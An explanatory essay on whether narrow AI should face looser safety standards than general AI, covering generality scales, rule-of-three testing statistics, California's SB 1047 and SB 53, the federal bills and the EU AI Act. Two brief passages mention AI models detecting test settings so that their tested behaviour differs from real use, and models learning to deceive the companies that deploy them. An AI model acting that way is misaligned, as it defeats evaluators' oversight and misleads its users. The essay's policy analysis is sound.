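# Should narrow AI face a looser safety standard than general AI, and where is the line between them?

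## What narrow AI, general AI and a looser standard mean

Narrow AI does one task, or a few closely related tasks. A credit-scoring model, for example, takes facts about a loan applicant and estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. General-purpose AI does many tasks that have little to do with each other. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, writes essays, describes images and debugs code. A company can build it into a homework tutor or a tool for lawyers without changing the underlying model.

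Narrow and general AI can both harm people, and governments now write safety rules for both, but people disagree about whether the rules should be equally strict. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that risk arises in the application, so regulators should target uses such as hiring or lending and mostly leave the technical properties of models alone. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, observe that a model acquires its dangerous capabilities in training, that every product built on it inherits them, and that nobody can see them by looking at a single product. This is a reason to give general models duties of their own, and perhaps to go easier on narrow systems. The disagreement is hard to settle while "narrow", "general" and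 "looser" each have more than one meaning.

### How developers build each kind

To build a credit-scoring model, a developer collects old loan applications, each with a record of whether the borrower repaid, and adjusts the model until its outputs match the records. Computer scientists call this supervised learning. The developer hopes the model will then score new applicants accurately. The important point for a regulator is that somebody chose the task before training began.

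A general-purpose language model starts with self-supervised pre-training. The developer trains the model on a very large body of text to fill in hidden words or predict the next word. The text contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it. To predict words well in arbitrary sentences, a model has to form some internal representation of how language works. Wang and colleagues attribute the breadth of these models to that representation, which is also useful for tasks nobody had in mind during training.

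Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand good summaries of medical notes. A firm can fine-tune a model without knowing how the original developer built it, and without the developer knowing what the firm wants it for.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The most capable models need very large amounts of it. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. It also found that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from work after pre-training and from extra computation when the model is used, which training compute does not include.

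Fine-tuned models can be hard to classify. Suppose a railway takes a general language model, fine-tunes it on ticket enquiries and blocks every other topic. Wang and colleagues would still class the model as general-purpose because it keeps its broad internal representation. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) likewise counted a system as general-purpose if its developer derived it from a general-purpose model. Someone who looks only at what the product does would call it narrow, and the technical facts don't settle which classification is right.

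### Generality as a matter of degree

The best-known attempt to put AI systems on a scale is Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). The scale is meant to track progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. It rates systems on performance, which is how well they do a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, and on generality, which is the range of tasks on which they reach a given level of performance.

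| Performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1. Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, toxicity detectors | None listed |
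| 3. Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None listed |
| 4. Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None listed |
| 5. Superhuman: better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None listed |

The examples date from 2023, and the language models among them are long out of date. A revision in September 2025 kept the placements and renamed the fourth level, formerly "Virtuoso". The grid is still useful for separating capability from generality, which people confuse. AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence, ranks at the top for capability and at the bottom for generality, which shows that a narrow system can be extremely powerful.

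The generality axis is weaker than the performance axis. It has only two categories, while performance has six levels, and Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count and what share of them a system must master. They also hold that nobody can list all the tasks a sufficiently general system could do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) offers a finer scale, with six steps from no ability at all (G.0) to the full range of human cognitive tasks (G.5). It rates AlphaGo, which plays only the board game Go, at G.1, a Waymo driverless car at G.2 because driving combines several related tasks, and ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3.

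More recent work draws on human psychology to measure generality. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) divides cognition into ten domains, adapts tests that psychologists use on people, and combines the results into one percentage. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, though both models have since been superseded. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), DeepMind's successor to its grid, also has ten categories, such as perception, memory and reasoning, but keeps them separate. A system and a representative sample of adults take the same tests, and the resulting profile shows the share of people the system beats in each category. Good tests do not yet exist for several categories, including attention and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues also warn that such a profile is no substitute for testing a system in the setting where people will use it, a limit that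 matters a good deal for safety rules.

None of these scales has a natural break between narrow and general. One reason, as *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) points out, is that the number of tasks depends on how finely one describes them. If "social media" counts as a single use, an encryption program looks far more general than a social network, because encryption has uses everywhere. If a chatbot's use is "next-token prediction", the chatbot looks narrow. The paper proposes counting the tasks that outside users can ask a system to do. This helps, but someone still has to decide when two requests are the same task.

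AlphaFold shows that careful people can disagree widely about what counts as narrow AI. Morris and colleagues classify it as a narrow system with a single task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because users can adapt models of this sort to predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind and design new peptides. AlphaFold 3 does handle more kinds of molecule, but the report's reason would also apply to much of what people did with the earlier version.

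### Two ways for a standard to be looser

A safety standard limits risk and requires evidence that the system stays under that limit. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, treats these two parts separately in a method for testing systems such as obstacle detectors on trains. The customer sets a quality target and a significance level, which is roughly the chance they will accept of a bad system passing by luck. Together, these determine how many tests are required.

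"A looser standard for narrow AI" could mean two different policies. A regulator could tolerate more risk from narrow systems, for example by letting them fail once in 1,000 uses when general systems may fail only once in 10,000. Or it could hold every system to one failure in 10,000 uses but require less evidence that narrow systems meet that limit.

Tolerating more risk needs a justification that the people who bear the risk could accept. Narrowness alone does not seem to be one, since an applicant whom a credit model wrongly rejects is no better off if the model can do nothing else. Other reasons, such as milder consequences or large benefits, might justify more risk, but they would apply equally to a general system doing the same job. Asking for less evidence of safety only requires showing that less evidence is enough, which is sometimes true for a system with one task because there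 is less to test.

### The rule of three

Surgeons faced the underlying problem long before AI developers did. A surgeon who has done 100 operations of a new kind without a death can't conclude that the death rate is zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains that such data support only an upper limit. If something has not happened in n cases, and n is over 30, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The surgeon's death rate could therefore still be as high as 3%.

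The rule takes three lines to derive. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use. The chance that it gets through n independent tests without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now look for the failure rate at which a clean run would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

A developer therefore needs to run about 30,000 tests without a failure to show a failure rate under 1 in 10,000. One failure raises the upper limit on the rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests, so a developer who expects one should plan for about 47,000 tests.

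The 3 in the formula comes from the choice of 95% confidence. A regulator willing to accept 50% could replace it with 0.7 and require only 7,000 tests. But a system failing at exactly the limit would then pass half the time instead of one time in twenty, and worse systems would also pass more often. Lowering the confidence level therefore means tolerating more risk, even if it looks like only asking for less evidence. The defensible way to require less evidence is to keep the 95% and ask for fewer tests because there is less to test.

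For a system with one task, there often is. The credit-scoring model needs one set of 30,000 applications drawn from real use. Take instead a general system with 100 distinct uses, and suppose the regulator wants each of them shown to be safe. That comes to 100 sets, or 3 million tests. (Strictly it is more. If all 100 uses sat right at the limit, about five would pass by luck, and 95% confidence in all 100 claims together takes about 76,000 tests for each use.)

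Spreading 30,000 tests evenly over the 100 uses isn't enough to show that each use meets the limit. If no test fails, the average failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, but 300 tests per use can only show that each use's rate is below 3/300, or 1 in 100. One use, such as questions about drug doses, could still fail a hundred times as often as the limit allows. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists can also apply the rule group by group, setting separate limits for different ages and for men and women.

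The size of this burden depends on whether safety carries over from one use to the next. If a model that summarises contracts reliably also summarises medical notes reliably, one test set can cover both. Developers of general models rely on something like this when they test broad capabilities such as reasoning. Wang and colleagues think the link between those scores and performance on actual tasks is "often quite tenuous", whereas a one-task system has an obvious target to test, a bounded set of inputs and reproducible results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and what happens after release. Some carry-over surely exists, but nobody can reliably measure how much, so a regulator cannot simply assume it.

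Testers can also learn more from each test by using skilled attackers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same statistics to suites of prompts that try to draw harmful answers out of AI models. For harms that occur once in 100 attempts, 299 clean prompts are enough to keep the chance of wrongly certifying a model below 5%, and a widely used suite called AdvBench has 520. For rare catastrophic harms, existing suites are too small by several orders of magnitude. A skilled attack campaign could provide more evidence per test. If a hypothetical campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failure would cut the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 clean results from ordinary prompts to provide equally strong evidence that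 a model does harm once in 2,000 prompts rather than once in 1,000. The campaign's success rates are invented, and it is hard to find an attack that separates dangerous models from safe ones so sharply. Still, the 3 million figure applies to only one method of testing, and general systems may be able to get some of the same assurance with less effort.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The rule of three requires independent tests. Thirty thousand slightly reworded copies of one loan application carry little more information than the original.

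It also requires test conditions that match real use. Wiesbrock gives the example of an image classifier that recognises cats correctly 95% of the time and dogs 85% of the time. One tester tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy. Another tries the same classifier on 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Both figures are correct, and they differ only because the mix of pictures differs. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, so a customer there should expect 90.7%.

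Developers of a narrow system can at least try to list the mix of situations it will meet in use. Makers of driverless vehicles do this by stating an operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds and weather the vehicle was designed for. The mix for a general system depends on whatever its users think to do with it. Some general models can also distinguish test settings from real deployment, which a credit scorer is unlikely to do, so their behaviour in tests may not match their behaviour in use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this has become more common and could let dangerous capabilities go unnoticed.

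A system that does only one task may still need testing under many different conditions. A train's obstacle detector does a single job, but Wiesbrock's model of its surroundings has to cover weather, track layout, signals, level crossings and whatever might be standing on the rails. Some combinations of these are rare and deadly, and an average over ordinary journeys barely reflects them. The lower requirement for evidence should therefore apply to systems whose conditions of use someone can describe and sample, which includes many narrow systems but not all. The railway's ticket chatbot might qualify for much of the same reduction, provided the blocks on other topics hold.

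### Errors per use and errors in total

A failure rate per use doesn't account for how often a system is used. A system that errs once in 10,000 uses makes 10,000 errors over 100 million uses, while one that errs once in 1,000 uses makes 1,000 errors over a million uses. If the errors are equally bad, the first system does ten times as much damage, even though its failure rate is a tenth as high.

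That calculation doesn't depend on breadth, so either system could be the narrow one. In practice, breadth and reach often go together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by early 2026. But a single-task system inside a popular product can reach as many. The severity of each error also varies independently of breadth and reach. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* has a second scale for how much a system can change its surroundings, on which the Waymo car scores well above ChatGPT-3.5 (E.4 against E.2), although the car is the narrower system.

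Wider use can also increase the amount of testing a system needs. Suppose a regulator wants no more than 1,000 errors from the system with 100 million uses. The tolerable error rate falls to 1 in 100,000, and by the rule of three, showing that the system meets it takes 300,000 tests without an error. A narrow system needs less testing because it has only one task, but a huge number of users can cancel that advantage.

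### Five places to draw the line

A law that treats narrow and general AI differently has to say which is which, or find some other feature to stand in for the difference. Lawmakers have five main candidates:

1. The training method. Self-supervised training on broad data puts a model on one side, and supervised training for a chosen task puts it on the other.
2. The breadth of what the model can do, whatever its developer meant it for.
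3. The training compute, with stricter duties above some number of operations.
4. The intended use, as the maker or the deploying firm states it.
5. The number of people the system reaches.

Rules that depend on a model's training method, breadth or compute are model-based, while rules that depend on its intended use are use-based. A rule that depends on the number of people reached fits neither category well, because that number can change from month to month while the model and its purpose stay the same.

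Real laws mix these criteria. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, for instance, refers to both training method and breadth. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China and found that three-quarters of the binding instruments in their sample do not define general-purpose AI. Precise definitions appeared mostly in guidance and strategy papers, where they have little legal effect.

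## California's dispute over regulating models or uses

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, sponsored by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million. The cost condition was a later amendment. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that critics expected computing to get cheaper, so a fixed number of operations would eventually cover far more than the leading models. The bill also covered companies that spent $10 million fine-tuning a large model. Wiener defended these figures by saying they would exempt most smaller startups, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

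A developer above the line would have had to submit a safety plan to the state explaining how it would test for and prevent "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes that cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. It would also have owed a legal duty of reasonable care to avoid such harms, and the attorney general could have sued for damages if it failed. Developers would also have had to be able to switch off any model under their direct control, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. These requirements would have been the same whether a hospital or a games studio used the model.

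### Newsom's two objections

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill took no account of where people deploy a system, or whether it makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. He objected that a large model would face strict standards even for trivial tasks. He also thought the focus on large, expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

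These objections lead to different laws. Suppose a hospital uses a small model to calculate insulin doses and a very large language model to write its canteen menus. SB 1047 would have covered the language model but not the dosing model. If that is the objection, the remedy is to regulate by use, with rules for drug dosing that apply to every system that does it, whatever its size.

The warning about smaller models is that a model can be dangerous even if it was cheap to train or does only one thing. Regulating uses addresses this danger when regulators know about the use and can inspect it, as with the insulin doses. It does much less about a small model that designs toxins, because a person using it to cause harm would do so in secret, and no rule for hospitals or banks would reach them. A lawmaker who took the warning seriously would probably want more regulation of models, with a trigger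 that covers the dangerous small ones. Biological design models are the obvious test of whether such models exist.

"Smaller" and "specialized" are also different properties. A compute threshold exempts a chatbot small enough to run on a phone, even though it is general, and might cover a weather model that needs a supercomputer, even though it is specialized.

Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted any regulation to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. When he vetoed the bill, he announced an expert review whose leaders included the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li.

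### The case for regulating uses

The veto message only hints at an argument for use-based regulation. Wang and colleagues spell it out, starting with what narrow systems have in common. Models that screen job applicants, score borrowers or vet tenants all help somebody make a decision about a person, so they raise much the same concerns about whether the decision is fair, whether anyone can explain it, and who is responsible for a mistake. One set of rules can sensibly cover them all. Colorado passed a law of this kind in 2024, with duties for developers of "high-risk" systems across many fields.

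The uses of a general-purpose model don't share a single concern. One model can screen job applicants, where the concern is discrimination; write children's stories, where it is unsuitable content; draft legal documents, where it is invented facts or leaked client secrets; and complete code, where it is security holes. A legislator who wants a single rule for the model has to set these differences aside and rely mostly on technical properties, such as the model's size or training compute. Those properties are easy to define and measure, but they don't correspond to any particular harm. Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

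A compute threshold may miss a bot that spreads misinformation, because such a bot needs little computing power, and may cover a harmless climate model that needs a lot. Companies can also redesign their products to escape a technical definition. Wang and colleagues give an example from farming. European law put special controls on crops altered with recombinant DNA, a technique for inserting chosen genetic material. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations, to breed commercially useful crops. These crops escaped the controls, though their risks may be as great or greater.

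SB 1047 would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Wang and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this well for a model in isolation, since the harm also depends on who uses the model, how a company has adapted it and what checks are in place. Even changing the prompt can alter a model's performance on what looks like the same task.

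A credit-scoring model is much easier to examine. The developer can hold back some old applications from training, run the model on them and compare its scores with whether the borrowers repaid. Wang and colleagues call such a test targeted, well-scoped and reproducible.

This supports different rules for narrow and general AI, but not necessarily looser ones for narrow AI. If a lender can test its model cheaply and convincingly, a regulator has less reason to excuse it from testing. The strictest rule that Wang and colleagues discuss is a ban by some state and local governments on the use of facial recognition, which is narrow because it does a single task.

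Wang and colleagues also allow a large exception, accepting technical triggers as a last resort when rules about uses are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits outweigh its costs. Their leading example is catastrophic harm, such as an attack with biological weapons made with AI's help, where punishment would come too late. Even there, they want regulators to look at every step between a bad intention and an attack. An attacker needs materials and laboratory skill as well as a design, so controls on the sale of biological materials may do more good than controls on a model, at least until AI makes those materials or skills unnecessary.

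The critical harms in SB 1047 were catastrophic by definition, so the bill's aim fits the exception fairly well. The remaining objections are that compute was a poor trigger and that tests before release may not reveal much. These faults are serious, but a better rule about models might fix them.

### Dangers that arise before use

Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules about uses would miss the worst risks from leading models, because products built on a model inherit dangers that arise in its training. For example, a model might learn to deceive people, and the companies that use it usually couldn't tell and may even be its victims. A law that puts duties on an AI system's users makes little sense if the system is likely to defraud them.

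Regulating uses is also difficult because there are so many users. The blogger thezvi argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that if a state lets companies develop unsafe systems and then restricts what people may do with them, it cannot enforce the restrictions. This argument is persuasive for deliberate misuse, where the offender may be anonymous and need only succeed once, but it is weaker for lending or hiring. Banks and large employers are easy to find, they keep records, and regulators have policed their decisions for decades without inspecting customers' computers.

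Use-based rules can also be very broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine House Bill 1709, which the Texas legislature considered until March 2025. It covered both narrow and general AI, and required risk-management plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to a job, a loan or other services. The bill defined "decision" so loosely that smaller choices leading to the final one could count. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment because the site's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. So might an employer who asked a chatbot to help write the job description. A court could have read the bill more sensibly, but employers would have had to rely on it doing so.

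### How a weak rule can reduce safety

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use game theory to show that weak rules on the companies that adapt AI for particular fields can make products less safe than no rules at all.

In their game, a generalist company builds a general-purpose model and a specialist company adapts it for one field, such as medicine. The regulator moves first by announcing a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to split the revenue. Next, the generalist chooses how much safety to build in and pays for it, and the specialist can then add more at its own expense. If either company walks away, both get nothing.

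In the simplest version, revenue depends only on the safety of the finished product. Call the safety level g when the generalist has finished and s when the specialist has. If the companies split the revenue evenly and every other constant is 1, their profits are:

Generalist: s/2 − g²

Specialist: s/2 − (s − g)²

Because of the squares, each further improvement costs more than the last. With no regulation, the specialist does best by adding 0.25 to whatever it receives. The generalist foresees this and also does best by contributing 0.25, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.5.

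If the regulator requires only the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, the generalist can stop spending on safety, because the law makes the specialist provide all of it. The specialist complies because it still earns slightly more than nothing. Safety falls to 0.49. Without the rule, the specialist would have added only its usual 0.25, and revenue would have fallen too far for the generalist to stop spending.

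| Rule | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A drop of 0.01 is small, but a weaker rule can reduce safety more. With an even split of revenue, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, and safety can fall by almost a quarter. A minimum of 0.5 or more cannot backfire in this way. Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this simple form has some minimum that backfires, however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

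The last row of the table shows a better policy. When the regulator sets suitable minimums for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without regulation. They could not reach this result by a private promise. Once the generalist had paid for its half, the specialist would make more money by adding 0.25 than the 0.5 it had promised, so the promise would be credible only if the law required it.

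This result is a theorem about a simplified market and uses no data from real companies. It assumes that customers pay for safety and that safety can be measured by a single number, although Laufer and colleagues also found that regulation could backfire in simulations where companies chose performance as well as safety. The result also covers only specialists that adapt another company's general model. A bank that trains its own credit-scoring model from scratch doesn't depend on a general-model developer that might neglect safety. The game is therefore an argument against regulating only the last company in a chain, but it doesn't settle how strict the rules should be for narrow systems built without a general model.

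### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation, which would apply to companies rather than to models or uses. The law would cover a whole company once it spends enough on advanced AI.

Part of their case is that compute thresholds were already failing. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a language model trained to reason at length before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet its training almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Much of the gain came from letting the model compute for longer when answering.

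How to count training computation is also open to dispute. A law would have to specify whether the total includes computation used to generate training data with another model, and computation used in training runs that fail and start again. If states set different rules, their laws could cover a model in one state but not in another. A legislature could avoid the counting by regulating any model shown to have dangerous abilities, but developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities.

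A company's spending changes more slowly than its technology. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, which American law often regulates as institutions because a failure anywhere in a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, the law can approve drugs one at a time, since what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory doesn't usually make that pill more dangerous. Regulating the AI company would also cover risks that belong to no particular model, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee. The company's duties could range from regular disclosure to inspections as strict as those at nuclear plants.

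The proposal expressly leaves aside narrow systems, naming those that process insurance claims, classify images or recognise faces. Its sample legal text would cover a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, counting only research on models meant to perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks". A company could therefore spend $2 billion on software that only drives cars and remain outside the law. Someone would still have to separate general research from narrow research before applying the spending limit.

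A small laboratory with a dangerous specialised model would also escape regulation, the possibility Newsom raised. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede a version of this problem. They say large companies would still need regulating if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the leading ones, but they admit to having no very good answer for everyone else.

### What California passed instead

After the veto, state legislators focused less on liability and more on transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California's next attempt, Senate Bill 53, became law in 2025 and requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

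Although Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for relying on computation and cost, SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

This definition leaves out the specialised models that the veto message warned about. A model that learned only from protein sequences and only designs proteins would probably fail all three conditions, and failing any one is enough to exclude it. Training it with more computing power would not change that. Under SB 1047, a specialised model could in principle have qualified if its training was large and expensive enough, because the thresholds did not depend on how broad the model was.

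The new wording fixes one fault that Wang and colleagues found in compute thresholds. A huge climate model can no longer fall under a law about frontier AI, because it isn't a foundation model. But the same wording exempts any dangerous specialised model, however large, so the law misses more dangerous models than a compute threshold alone would. The governor who signed it had previously warned about specialised models.

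SB 53 also has an entity-based part. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws use a company's revenue to identify "large frontier developers". A developer can still count as a frontier developer without meeting the revenue test. The law therefore combines breadth, compute and company size, but its criteria do not include where the model is deployed, which was the point Newsom had pressed hardest.

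Narrow AI in California is still subject to existing laws. A lender's credit model, for example, must comply with lending law. But SB 53 does not require developers of narrow models to publish a safety framework. The state therefore requires less evidence about the safety of these models, though it has not said it will accept more risk from them.

### Three federal bills

By December 2026 members of Congress had proposed three substantial bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in place, so SB 53 could remain in force under any of them.

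| Bill | Main sponsors | Who evaluates models | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government staff inside the companies | Binding safety standards and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

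The FRONTIER Act has changed most. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Trahan introduced the original in July 2026, with duties that varied with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally left regulation of deployment and use to the states, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. The revised bill drops the override, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

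The MONITOR Act focuses on release and would require developers to get a licence before putting an advanced model on the market. This is closer to how regulators treat new drugs than to anything in SB 53.

The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier, with government evaluators testing a model before its developer used it even inside the company. The regulator could also limit the growth of capabilities or require a set level of human oversight during development. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. A rule about hiring or medical use could not do that, because nobody outside the company has used the model at that stage. The bill would also cover harm after release by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, but emergency powers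 to halt a model would start almost immediately.

The bill's sponsors describe its subject as frontier artificial intelligence, and the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. How far any of the three bills reaches into specialised AI will depend on the definition Congress adopts. If Congress borrows California's foundation-model test, specialised models will be excluded regardless of how much computing power went into them. A threshold based only on compute would cover the largest specialised models but not the small ones. The hospital's insulin model would fall outside either definition, and its safety would depend on medical-device law.

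## How the EU AI Act separates general-purpose models from narrow ones

The European Union would probably regulate an insulin-dosing model that falls outside California's law and the federal bills. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, has one set of rules for AI systems used for risky purposes and another for general-purpose models. A single product can fall under both.

### Rules for risky uses

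The Act lists uses that make an AI system "high-risk", including hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent check under EU safety law. Many medical devices qualify this way. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must manage its risks, test its accuracy, document how it works and make human oversight possible. It must also show that the system meets these requirements before selling it.

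None of this depends on how many tasks the system can do. But developers were already building narrow models for most of the listed uses, such as scoring borrowers and ranking job applicants, so much of the burden falls on narrow AI.

The Act exempts a listed system from high-risk status if it performs only "a narrow procedural task", such as spotting duplicate applications, and poses no significant risk. "Narrow" here means a minor step in a larger decision. A credit-scoring model also has just one task, but it can't use the exemption because it profiles people, and the Act treats every listed system that does so as high-risk.

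The European Commission's 2021 draft of the Act classified AI systems only by their use. Lawmakers were still negotiating when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity surprised lawmakers. A chatbot is hard to classify by use because its developer doesn't choose a single use, and its customers may use it both for purposes on the Act's list and for harmless ones. Lawmakers added a separate chapter on general-purpose models to the final law.

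### Rules for general-purpose models

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information about it to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of most open-source models do not have to produce the documentation. These duties cover disclosure and copyright but do not require any particular level of safety.

The Act imposes safety duties on providers of general-purpose models only if the models pose "systemic risk". The European Commission describes this as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

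The Act sets strict rules for narrow AI in sensitive uses and for the most capable general-purpose models. It requires little of most other AI, and usually hardly anything of a weather-forecasting model. An ordinary general-purpose model is therefore subject to lighter safety rules than a narrow system that ranks job applicants.

If a company builds its applicant-ranking system on someone else's general-purpose model, the model's developer has the duties for models and the company has the duties for high-risk uses. In the game that Laufer and colleagues analysed, the best outcome came from setting suitable safety minimums for both companies in such a chain. The Act does roughly this when the underlying model poses systemic risk. Otherwise, only the company that adapts the model has to meet safety requirements.

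### The test for generality

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that has "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of products. The article mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data as a typical feature, not a condition. It sets no minimum number of tasks and no method for counting them.

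Companies needed something they could check. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published that July, offer an indicative test with two conditions:

1. The model's training took more than 10²³ operations.
2. The model can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

The first condition comes from the Act's preamble, under which models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained by self-supervision on a lot of data, should count as general. The Commission estimated that training such a model typically takes about 10²³ operations. It had proposed a different figure in a public consultation, based partly on smaller models from academic and non-profit groups. It later dropped those examples because it thought they didn't represent the models the law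 should cover.

The European Commission chose language as a criterion for general-purpose models because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". It accepted that image and video models usually do less, but counted those that work from text as general-purpose because people can ask them for almost any picture.

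A model that fails the test is still general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. In exceptional cases, a model that passes the test can't do this and so isn't general-purpose. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The European Commission acknowledges that training compute is an imperfect proxy for generality. An alternative would be to measure generality with a set of tests, as Burnell and colleagues propose for AGI. The Commission had its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, study what should count as a general-purpose model, and experts assembled by the Centre advised on the guidelines. The July 2025 guidelines contain no test scores, but they leave open the possibility of using benchmarks later.

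### How the official examples come out

The guidelines apply the test to a series of hypothetical models, most of them trained with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold. The table lists five of them.

| Model trained with 10²⁴ operations | Does it pass the indicative test? | Is it general-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | Yes | Likely |
| Speech transcription | Yes, because it generates text | No, if transcription is all it does well |
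| Music from text prompts that include lyrics | Yes, because sung lyrics count as speech | No, if music is all it does well |
| Chess or video games | No | No |
| Weather forecasting | No | No |

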